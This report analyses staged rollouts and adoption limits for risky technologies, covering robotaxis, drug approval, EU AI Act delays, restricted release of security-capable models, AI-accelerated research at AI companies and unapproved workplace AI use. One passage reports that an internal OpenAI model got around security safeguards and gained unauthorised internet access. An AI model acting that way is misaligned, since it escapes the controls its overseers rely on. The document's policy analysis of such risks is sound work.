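The comparison is between early sales and a 20-year wait, so it is weak evidence against a staged rollout. Even in the early scenario, the cars take 40 years to reach 80 percent of miles. Suppose human drivers kill 37,000 people a year, as they did in 2016. Cars that are 10 percent safer and drive 1 percent of the miles would save about 37 of those lives a year, while cars that are 90 percent safer and drive 80 percent of the miles would save about 27,000. Keeping the fleet small for a year therefore leads to few extra deaths if growth later catches up, but up to 27,000 if it delays all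 later adoption by a year.

A more basic problem with admitting self-driving cars when they are 10 percent safer than human drivers is the difficulty of showing that they are. By the formula in *Driving to Safety*, showing that a car causes 10 percent fewer deaths takes about 51 billion miles of driving. Regulators who admit cars without that evidence are guessing, and a small fleet limits the harm if they are wrong. Cars that turned out to be 10 percent worse than human drivers would cause about 37 extra deaths a year if they drove 1 percent of all miles, and nearly 3,000 if they drove 80 percent.

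Kalra thought the right moment to deploy self-driving cars was probably between "just better than average" and nearly perfect, because one notorious crash could provoke a backlash that stopped the industry. Zipper (2026) is sceptical of the claim, now common among robotaxi supporters, that any rule hindering the cars in effect kills people. The claim holds only for a rule that delays cars known to be safer than human drivers, and much of the delay comes from finding out whether they are.

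### What drug trials find, and what they miss

Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* sets out the argument that a drug company can't excuse deaths in a trial by pointing out that people would have died of cancer anyway. Drug regulators accept some risk to patients but let it grow in steps. In the United States, a phase 1 trial typically gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people to find a safe dose. Phase 2 tests it on up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in perhaps 300 to 3,000. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then decides whether to approve the drug.

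Clinical trials done before a drug is approved can't reliably detect rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has only a 26 percent chance of including a single case. When a million people take the drug, about a hundred will have liver failure. The FDA therefore collects reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers after approval, and searches insurance and medical records for patterns.

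In *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (2002), Karen Lasser and colleagues measured how long after approval a drug's serious risks are discovered. They followed 548 drugs that the FDA approved between 1975 and 1999. Of these, 56 later received a black box warning, the FDA's most serious kind, or were withdrawn for safety reasons. After adjusting for newer drugs' shorter time on the market, they estimated that one drug in five would receive such a warning or be withdrawn within 25 years. Half of the warnings and withdrawals came within seven years of approval, and half of the withdrawals came within two.

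The seven years are counted up to the warning, not the first sign of trouble, so they partly reflect how slowly regulators and companies acted. Still, a rollout could hardly wait this long for harms to emerge. If use could double only every seven years, a drug would need more than 46 years to go from 1 percent of eligible patients to all of them. Lasser and colleagues instead advised doctors to avoid new drugs when an older one works as well, which slows adoption where patients lose least from the delay.

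How quickly people notice a harm depends on how often it happens and whether it resembles problems that are already common. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and about 20 million Americans had taken it by the time its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. A trial had found more heart attacks among Vioxx users as early as 2000, but Merck argued that the comparison drug had protected the other patients. Heart attacks are common, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to blame a painkiller. If an AI system wrongly refused a few more benefit claims than caseworkers do, the extra errors would be hard to notice for the same reason. To detect either harm, someone has to compare people exposed to the drug or AI system with a control group.

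The FDA restricts the distribution of some dangerous drugs even after approving them. In 1998 it approved thalidomide, which had caused severe birth defects around 1960, for a complication of leprosy. Doctors, pharmacies and patients have to register, women who could become pregnant need regular pregnancy tests, and pharmacies dispense only four weeks' supply at a time. Such rules can also stay in place after they are no longer needed. In 2025 the FDA ended a programme that had required patients to submit blood test results to get clozapine, a schizophrenia drug. It had concluded that the programme was no longer necessary and that the burden kept some people from treatment.

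### Deadlines and delay

Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the FDA, and the agency aims to decide applications by set deadlines. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black box warning.

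The estimates are imprecise because few drugs had such problems. For withdrawals, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the journal, and Carpenter and colleagues made corrections but stood by their conclusion. Nicholas Downing and colleagues found a smaller effect in a 2017 study. Of 222 drugs and biological treatments approved from 2001 to 2010, 71 later had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a boxed warning or an FDA safety alert. Approvals close to a deadline had about 1.9 times the rate of such problems. Yet products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer problems than the rest, perhaps because reviewers can decide easy cases quickly. Both studies are observational, but they suggest that the danger comes from rushing an unfinished review rather than from speed itself. A benefits agency that must clear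 its AI system by the end of the budget year faces similar deadline pressure.

Slow approval harms patients too. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews after the 1992 law brought benefits equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that companies later withdrew at no more than about 56,000 years. The first figure is indirect, because they converted economic gains into years of life. The law's fees also let the FDA hire more reviewers, so the estimate reflects the value of paying for more staff as much as the value of speed.

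### Approving a model's changes in advance

A pill stays the same after approval, but makers of AI medical devices want to keep improving their software. Requiring a new application for every update would leave known faults in place for months, while requiring none might mean that a hospital ends up using a model nobody had tested for use there. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA a middle option called the predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with the device and may later make the changes it describes without applying again.

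FDA guidance from December 2024 says that a plan for updating an AI medical device should describe the planned changes, explain how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a tool that looks for strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it every six months on scans from more hospitals. The plan could require each new version to find at least 92 percent of strokes in a fixed set of scans never used for training, with no more false alarms than before. The maker would not release a version that missed the target. If the maker wanted the tool to look for tumours as well, it would have to go back to the FDA.

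This gives each update its own stage gate, which most AI systems in offices lack. The gate's reliability depends on its test. Epic's sepsis tool also did well in validation, and a plan that relied on similar data could let through one bad version after another, so a version that passes should still go to a few hospitals first.

### Europe postpones its high-risk rules

The European Union's AI Act is broader than US device law. It lists high-risk uses, including hiring, exam marking and decisions on public benefits. Before selling a system for one of these uses, the supplier has to manage its risks, check its training data, document how it works and show that people can oversee it. The organisation using the system has to monitor it and assign trained staff to oversee it, and suppliers must report serious incidents. Like M-25-21, the Act sets conditions for introducing a system but doesn't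 limit how much its use can grow afterwards.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI inside products that already have safety rules, such as machinery. In 2026 the EU postponed the first date to December 2027 and the second to August 2028. Supporters of the delay rightly pointed out that the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready. But the EU delayed the checks without slowing adoption of the systems. If European firms took up such systems at the pace US firms are adopting AI, and 25 percent used them in August 2026, 39 percent would use them by December 2027.

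The delay also has a lasting effect, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Suppliers therefore have 16 more months to sell systems that may never have to meet those duties, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The EU could have limited the use of high-risk systems during the delay, for instance by letting an employer use an unchecked hiring system for only a tenth of its applicants until the standards were ready.

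### Applying this to general AI systems

A robotaxi does one job, and the DMV can list which roads it may use and in what conditions. A drug is also approved for specific uses, but American doctors may legally prescribe it for others, so its use can spread beyond what the trials tested. General chatbots are more like drugs in this respect, as their use in patient care at Veterans Affairs showed. An agency can limit a chatbot more like a robotaxi by approving it for named tasks and blocking access to the data and tools it would need for others.

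Harms are also easier to count on the road. Police and insurers record crashes, and dividing crashes by miles driven gives a rate to compare with that of human drivers. Bad advice from a chatbot usually leaves no record, and nobody knows how often people would have received equally bad advice elsewhere. For decisions about benefits, rechecking a random sample of cases can supply the missing figures.

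The DMV could close the freeways to Waymo because it had authority over every driverless car in the state. No regulator has such authority over a general AI model, which may be sorting job applicants, drafting medical notes and answering tax questions at the same time. Separate regulators could still suspend the uses they each oversee, provided they learn of one another's incidents.

Frequent model changes are harder to deal with. Seven years of experience with a drug still apply to the pills sold today, but a supplier may replace a language model several times a year, so experience with one version may not apply to the next. Change plans for medical devices work because the maker can describe the coming changes and test each one against a narrow task. The supplier of a general model can't do that for every use its customers have found. However, a customer can test each new version for its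 own uses by keeping a fixed set of difficult cases, and refuse any version that handles them worse than the last.

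## What happens when research continues while adoption is held back

AI companies can keep training better models while a limit slows adoption by their customers. A benefits agency that takes two years to expand its use of AI from one office to forty may finish with a model several generations newer than the one it first tested. The gap between what AI can do and what most people have seen it do also widens. This gap can make people safer if those who get the newest models early use the time to prepare everyone else, but it can also leave everyone else facing a sudden change.

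### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the useful part of this gap an "adaptation buffer", the limited period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI but few attackers can do it yet.

The buffer ends because a capability gets cheaper to reproduce after someone first achieves it. If the cost falls by a factor r each year, a capability that first cost C₀ comes within reach of someone with a budget of C₁ after

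ln(C₀/C₁) / ln r years

In a hypothetical case where a dangerous capability costs $100 million today, an attacker with $1 million could afford it in two years if costs fell tenfold a year, or in one year if they fell a hundredfold. Toner therefore thinks that trying to withhold such a capability forever would require more and more surveillance and eventually fail.

Governments and companies can gain time to prepare for a dangerous AI capability by delaying its wide release or recognising it sooner. AI companies look for such capabilities by testing, for example, whether their models help novices make biological weapons. Better forecasts add time without keeping anyone from using AI. Toner suggests using the time to help power and water companies rework their security, build new defensive tools and plan the recovery from a large attack.

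*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also recommends preparation as a complement to limits on development and diffusion. Such limits become harder to maintain as more developers build advanced systems, and they block useful applications along with harmful ones.

Toner admits that a buffer may be too short, especially if several threats arrive within a few years. A new technique could also make models already in wide use much better at hacking, which would end the buffer immediately. The idea applies to people who misuse AI, and Toner is much less confident that society could adapt in the same way to AI systems that escape human control.

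### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI released GPT-2, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT, in stages in 2019. In February it published a version about a twelfth the size of the full model, because it feared people would use the full model for spam and fake news. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

Outside researchers studied the larger versions of GPT-2 during the nine months that OpenAI withheld the full model. In a Cornell University study, readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the smaller version released in August. OpenAI's *GPT-2: 1.5B release* (2019) cites this small difference as a reason for releasing the full model. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then, but GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing. The delay also gave less protection than planned,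 because two recent graduates had published their own copy of the full-size model in August.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a better test of restricted release because it could already do serious damage. It had found severe flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare, as Willison explained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations the model so that they can find and fix flaws in their own software. Access changed several times during 2026:

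| Date | Who had access |
| --- | --- |
| 7 April | About 50 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation |
| 2 June | Anthropic began adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries |
| June | The US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, and Mythos 5, the successor, became unavailable |
| Later in 2026 | A set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 |
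| November | Vetted security teams and life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2, while the public got a version with safeguards, Fable 5.2 |

Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists the first partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the June additions. The government order, reported in CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, shut out foreign defenders as well as foreign attackers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 use the same underlying model, but Fable's safeguards block or limit what it does in risky areas.

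By late May, the partners and Anthropic had identified more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found about 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious, and Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. An older Claude model had found fewer than a tenth as many flaws in a comparable scan of an earlier version of Firefox.

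Fixing the flaws took much longer than finding them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. In June, Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic had not released enough detail for outsiders to judge its results. The shortfall continued into November. According to a count by the security firm VulnCheck, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers.

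If those 217 fixes took the seven months since April, the remaining 4,866 would take another 13 years at the same pace. The actual pace may be faster, because maintainers can fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger, and AI can help write patches. Even so, another six months of restricted access would do little for software whose maintainers have no time to fix it. Many volunteer projects lack the staff that allowed Mozilla to use the buffer.

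Access also reached few of the organisations that need it. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced security tools, but by June it had chosen about 200. It gave priority to software that many people depend on. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The number of partners had roughly quadrupled in eight weeks, and if it had kept quadrupling at that pace, it would have reached 200,000 by about March 2027.

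In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, so even that rapid growth might have been too slow. The delay did give Anthropic time to build Fable's safeguards, which it said in June it did not yet have. But its November pause on releasing new frontier models suggests that it still wants better safeguards.

### A bigger jump when the limit ends

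OpenAI has long argued for releasing AI to the public gradually. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman wrote that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI generally smarter than people, "is better than a sudden one" because it gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand the technology, experience its benefits and drawbacks first-hand, adapt the economy, make rules, and decide what they want from AI while the stakes are still relatively low. He also thought companies would handle the problems of deployment best by learning quickly from use and making careful corrections.

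Altman added that if powerful AI arrives sooner, it may improve more slowly afterwards, because the world will have fewer spare chips for a sudden leap. Limiting adoption can also create a reserve of trained models that customers have never used. The faster models improve, the larger this reserve becomes. If they now improve twice as fast as before, a six-month delay withholds as much progress as a one-year delay once did.

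For the benefits agency, the number of users and the system's abilities could both jump at a stage gate. Suppose it tests a model that drafts decisions for a caseworker, and eighteen months later opens the system to all forty offices with a model that can question claimants, check their bank records and stop payments by itself. The caseworkers have learned to correct drafts but have never had to stop an agent halfway through a task.

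The agency can avoid much of this by limiting how widely it uses AI while still updating the model. The twelve caseworkers in the first office could try each new model on old claims, then on low-stakes live ones, while the other offices wait. They would keep learning about the newest models, and a mistake would affect few people. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wants the whole world to experiment with as many new uses of AI as possible, because people may discover new kinds of jobs that way. A dozen caseworkers can't make all those discoveries, so a tight limit on users would still mean missing some of them.

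People can also learn about a risk from a model they have never used. In the same essay, Amodei says that Mythos Preview proved AI's strategic importance, and that policymakers have become more willing to act. Hardly any policymakers could have tried the model. A restricted release with public results may therefore prepare governments for a danger such as hacking. It probably does less to prepare teachers or caseworkers for changes in their work, because those changes depend on many small details that no announcement covers.

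Gradual release has not kept AI progress gradual. Companies have sold a long series of improving models since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, yet progress at Anthropic has recently sped up, apparently in large part because of the company's own use of AI.

### AI companies as their own first customers

AI companies usually adopt new models before anyone else does. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. This increase shows how heavily the company relies on its own product, though it doesn't mean that progress has increased by the same amount. A rule that limits how many outside firms or agencies may use a model does not affect this internal work.

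Limiting adoption would not prevent incidents like the Hugging Face breach. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

The most detailed evidence about AI use inside a company comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

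METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw early signs that it could soon.

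The acceleration is harder to see in public models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. If companies keep more of their best models to themselves, outsiders will find it harder to notice such changes from the products they use.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling of progress implies a much larger boost to researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through better methods and more computing for training. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the acceleration, so it must have come from better methods. If better methods had provided half of the earlier progress, they would now have to arrive three times as fast to double the total.

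Researchers also need computing for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the speed at which they find better methods is

R = √(L × C)

where L is the work that researchers get done and C is the computing available for their experiments. To triple R without adding to C, L has to rise ninefold. Cotra's range is a four- to ninefold increase, and then perhaps tenfold today because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally put the boost at about twelvefold. The model is crude, and people often misjudge how much time AI saves them. Still, a widely used office assistant that made caseworkers ten times as productive would be extraordinary, so the gap between AI companies and other adopters may already be very large.

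Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from speeding up other developers. Anthropic's public account had also been less alarming than its private one. In August it told the public that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic privately put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible.

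METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for progress sped up by AI, based on the models it expected to build. A stage gate for internal use needs someone outside the company who can see the internal figures.

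### What a speed limit would restrict

Amodei's proposed speed limit would apply to this internal use, making a company wait before using a new model to improve its successors. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait exempts safety and security work. During that time, a researcher could use the new model to look for flaws in the company's network but not to design a better training method. The company would be limiting adoption by task, like a benefits agency that lets an AI system summarise letters but not decide claims.

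The boundary could be hard to enforce. A researcher who asks the model to speed up a safety test may end up with software that also speeds up training. Researchers could also keep using the company's older models for any kind of research, so they would not go back to working without AI during the wait.

Making capability researchers wait to use new models slows research more when better models arrive more often, or when each is a larger improvement on the last. Suppose a company trains a significantly better model every 90 days. With a 14-day wait, its capability researchers would use the previous model about a sixth of the time. With a 60-day wait, they would use it two thirds of the time, and with a 90-day wait they would always be one model behind.

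Amodei's other legislative proposals would also require developers to assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally, and would let testers block internal training as well as public release. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), Anthropic has already postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

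Limits on adoption would still let companies develop more capable models. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for "building the brakes", or giving people the option to restrain development if they get stronger evidence that safety requires it. Limits on adoption can't replace that option when the danger arises before a model has any customers.

### How limits on customers affect research

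AI companies pay for research partly with revenue from customers. As revenue grows, they can buy more computing power, which helps them produce better models that earn more revenue. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Growth has slowed since then, at least at Anthropic, whose revenue rose 47 percent in the third quarter after rising 144 percent in the second, according to Fortune.

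A broad limit on adoption would therefore slow research eventually, but it could speed it up at first. Chips that no longer serve customers can run experiments. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing, of which it uses 40 for customers, 20 for experiments and 40 for training, and its total triples each year. A limit then halves customers' use, and the company moves the 20 spare units to experiments. Because it earns less, its total now grows by only half each year. If it keeps the same shares and the researchers get the same amount of work done either way, Cotra's equation gives:

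| Year | Computing for experiments without the limit | With the limit | Research speed with the limit compared with none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 1.41 times |
| 2 | 60 | 60 | The same |
| 3 | 180 | 90 | 0.71 times |

After two years, the company has done more research with the limit than it would have done without it, and it falls behind only in the third year. If dangerous capabilities were less than two years away, the limit could make them arrive sooner. The early boost would be larger if the company used some of the spare chips to run AI agents that do research, because L would then rise along with C.

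These numbers are invented, and funding might fall sooner. Investors pay for chips years before the revenue arrives, so they could cut funding as soon as they expected a limit on adoption. But a company that had already signed long contracts for computing would have a strong reason to use it for something.

Most limits that agencies set for themselves are far too small to have either effect. If one benefits agency spends an extra year on its pilot, its supplier loses some sales but hardly any of the money that pays for research. A pause on new models costs a supplier less than a cap on all use, because customers keep paying for the old ones. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced its release pause, which suggests investors didn't expect a large loss, though share prices move for many reasons.

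To estimate the effect of a broad limit, a regulator would need to know how each company divides its computing power among customers, experiments, training and safety work, and how that division changes when sales slow. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment. With such figures, a regulator could require a company to use the chips freed by a limit for safety work, or at least find out whether the company had used them to train its next model sooner.

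## Whether limits move risk to less cautious users, firms and countries

A limit on adoption prevents harm only if the restricted use stops. A caseworker whose office has no AI tool can open a chatbot on a phone, a customer can move to a company with looser rules, and a firm can replace an American model with a Chinese one that is free to download. If the use moves to people who are careless enough, the limit increases harm.

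### When a limit backfires

Suppose a limit holds back U units of use, each of which would have carried a risk r. A share s of that use moves elsewhere (the leakage), and there each unit carries k times the risk. This k is a ratio of risks and has nothing to do with the growth constant of the S-curve. The limit changes total risk by

−U·r + s·U·k·r = −U·r·(1 − s·k)

so total risk falls only if s·k is below 1.

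In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency stops its caseworkers from using AI to summarise 1,000 letters a week. The approved tool would have got 1 percent of them wrong, so the agency avoids 10 bad summaries. But if caseworkers paste 400 of the letters into a public chatbot that gets 3 percent wrong, they produce 12 bad summaries, two more than the approved tool would have produced.

| Risk per unit of use elsewhere (k) | Share that can move before the limit backfires |
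| --- | --- |
| The same | 100% |
| 1.5 times | 67% |
| 3 times | 33% |
| 12 times | 8% |

This is only an illustration, and it leaves out the benefits people lose when use simply stops. It also leaves out what the agency learns from a slow rollout, and those lessons may prevent far more harm than a few hundred leaked letters cause. Habits can outlast the limit too, since a caseworker who has used a private chatbot for a year may not give it up when the approved tool arrives. The formula also assigns the same risk to every unit of use, although twenty caseworkers with twenty different chatbots are a little less likely to make the same mistake at once.

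### Employees who use AI anyway

Most surveys of unapproved AI use come from companies with something to sell. PagerDuty, a software company, commissioned one, and MarketingProfs describes another by Cybernews, a security publication. Human Resources Director covers two more, one by the computer maker Lenovo in *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* and one by the careers site Resume Now in *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*. The largest survey is academic, though the consultancy KPMG collaborated on it. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) describes how the researchers ran it.

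| Sponsor | Sample | Date | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | More than 32,000 workers in 47 countries | November 2024 to January 2025 | 44% admitted using AI against their employer's policies |
| Cybernews | 1,003 employed US adults | August 2025 | 59% used AI tools their employer had not approved |
| Lenovo | 6,000 employees of large organisations in 12 countries | December 2025 to January 2026 | Up to a third used AI without oversight from the IT department |
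| PagerDuty | 1,250 office staff, outside IT, at large companies in four countries | April 2026 | 66% of those who had used AI for work had used tools they believed were off limits |
| Resume Now | 1,020 employees | May 2026 | 76% used tools they had found themselves |

The figures range from a third to three quarters partly because the questions differ. Workers can't violate an AI policy if their employer doesn't have one, and 41 percent of Resume Now's respondents had received no tools, training or guidance. In the Cybernews survey, 57 percent said their direct manager knew about and supported their use of unapproved tools, so much of this use isn't secret. Fortune cites a survey by the software company WalkMe in which 34 percent of workers didn't know which tools their employer had approved, so some of them presumably broke the rules by accident.

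These percentages count workers who have ever used an unapproved tool, whereas s is the share of restricted use that continues elsewhere because of the restriction. Surveys that ask people how they would react to a ban come a little closer to measuring s. The accounting firm EisnerAmper surveyed 1,017 US desk workers who had already used AI, and Accounting Today's *People say they'd use AI even if it was banned* reports that 28.3 percent would continue despite a ban and another 14.5 percent might. If use fell in proportion to the number of users, a ban would increase total risk when secret use was more than 3.5 times as risky as open use, or more than 2.3 times if all the undecided also continued. In a survey by Software AG, another software company, 46 percent of workers said they would refuse to give up their tools, according to TechRadar's *Shadow AI isn't going anywhere, so businesses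 should just give in*. Some people who say they would defy a ban may not do so in practice. However, the heaviest users have the strongest reason to continue, so the share of use that survives a ban could be larger than the share of users who continue.

Some employees who secretly use banned AI have reasons that a manager might accept. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) is an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals. Participants whose companies had banned generative AI described using it secretly, and some felt they had no choice. One said that nobody can press a string of buttons to read a chat message while a meeting waits for them. Secret users also took care to leave no trace of AI in their work, which would make it harder for an employer to find AI errors.

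In the spring of 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the country's data protection authority. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half for two days, then recovered. Searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, rose by 52 percentage points, and use of a tool for reaching the anonymous Tor network rose by 9.4 points. The researchers conclude that people probably got round the block.

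A later study, *Beyond Code* (2025), puts the immediate fall in the Italians' productivity at only 8.7 percent. It also finds that VPN searches surged until the ban ended, but its data don't show which programmers used a VPN. Some may have gone back to working without ChatGPT or switched to another tool. Leakage was probably high, but neither study measures it. A national block on one website also differs from a rule at work. An employer can block a site on its own computers and discipline people who evade the block, although half the workers in PagerDuty's survey had used personal devices to complete work tasks with AI.

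Nobody has a good estimate of k for employees. In the same survey, 34 percent had entered customer data into public AI tools, where their employer can neither check the answers nor delete the data. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites IBM's finding that organisations with a lot of unapproved AI paid $670,000 more per data breach, about 15 percent of that year's average cost. But this finding doesn't measure how often breaches happen, and a careless organisation may well have both more unapproved AI and worse breaches.

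The usual response is to offer staff an approved tool. Netskope, which sells software for monitoring and blocking cloud services, reports that the share of generative AI users at its customers who used personal apps fell from 78 to 47 percent during 2025, while the share with accounts managed by their employer rose from 25 to 62 percent. Help Net Security's *European AI adoption hits 99% with regulated data driving most policy violations* reports a larger shift in Europe, where the share of users with personal accounts fell from 79 to 43 percent.

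However, the total number of users tripled over the same year. With 47 percent of them on personal apps, that means about 80 percent more people used personal apps than before. Approved tools seem to have taken most of the growth without reducing the number of people using unapproved ones. They also increase overall use. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 7,000 workplaces and found that employers' investments in chatbots and training raised adoption. An agency can't expect an approved chatbot to keep AI use low, but it does gain the ability to see and check that use.

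Blocking AI apps works better when staff have an approved alternative. Netskope's customers block ten AI apps on average. The number of apps in use at an average organisation rose only from six to eight in a year, while the number on the market grew fivefold. But an approved tool can also be too restrictive. In a PagerDuty survey, 44 percent of respondents had used AI to work around the limits of the tools their company provided.

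How much AI use moves to unapproved tools also depends on what the agency limits. If it limits the number of users or the range of tasks, caseworkers can evade the rule by using a chatbot on their phones. A limit on the AI's authority is harder to evade, because a chatbot on a phone has no access to the payment system and can't refuse a claim. The agency could therefore give every caseworker an approved chatbot for summaries and letters within a month, and take two years to let any AI system decide claims. AI agents weaken this protection, because an agent running on an office computer can act through the employee's login. *Detecting Shadow AI* presents software for finding such agents, and an agency would need something like it before relying on a limit on authority.

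### Firms that fear losing customers

Anna Tavis, who teaches human capital management at New York University, describes the problem for employers as "pretty much a prisoner's dilemma" in Dunham (2026), *AI's slowdown fight isn't just tech's problem, it's every employer's*. No company wants to freeze its AI deployment alone. Suppose two insurers compete for the same customers, and each can roll out AI claims handling slowly or fast. The table gives the first insurer's yearly profit in millions of dollars, with invented numbers, and the second insurer faces the same choice:

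| | Rival goes slowly | Rival goes fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goes slowly | 10 | 4 |
| Goes fast | 12 | 6 |

Each firm earns $2 million more by going fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore go fast and earn $6 million each, although they would earn $10 million each if both went slowly. Each loses the $4 million difference to mistakes and hurried spending, and neither gains customers from the other.

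A rule that binds both insurers solves this problem. If going fast brings a $3 million fine, each insurer does better by going slowly, whatever the other does, and neither ever pays the fine. Tavis thinks that only the government can regulate every employer at once and that a company acting alone would in effect surrender. Such a rule is unlikely in the United States soon. Dunham reports that President Trump called the safety warnings behind the campaign to pace AI a "hoax". The theorems about adaptive speed limits cover only a single firm, so they don't resolve the problem either.

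Economists and computer scientists have studied when cautious competitors lose such races, usually with AI developers in mind. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids disaster. A disaster leaves every team with 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e measures how much a team minds losing to a rival.

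If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each settles on

safety = μ / (n × e)

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If two teams mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), both choose full safety. Caution therefore loses when there are many competitors, when losing is very costly, and when teams are so evenly matched that cutting corners decides the race.

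Knowing more about rivals can make the race more dangerous. Suppose everyone can see that the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team can overtake by setting its safety level slightly more than Δ below the leader's. It prefers to do so unless the leader's safety level is Δ/e or lower, so a leader with a small lead must take large risks to stay ahead. With two teams and the same numbers as before, the average chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent.

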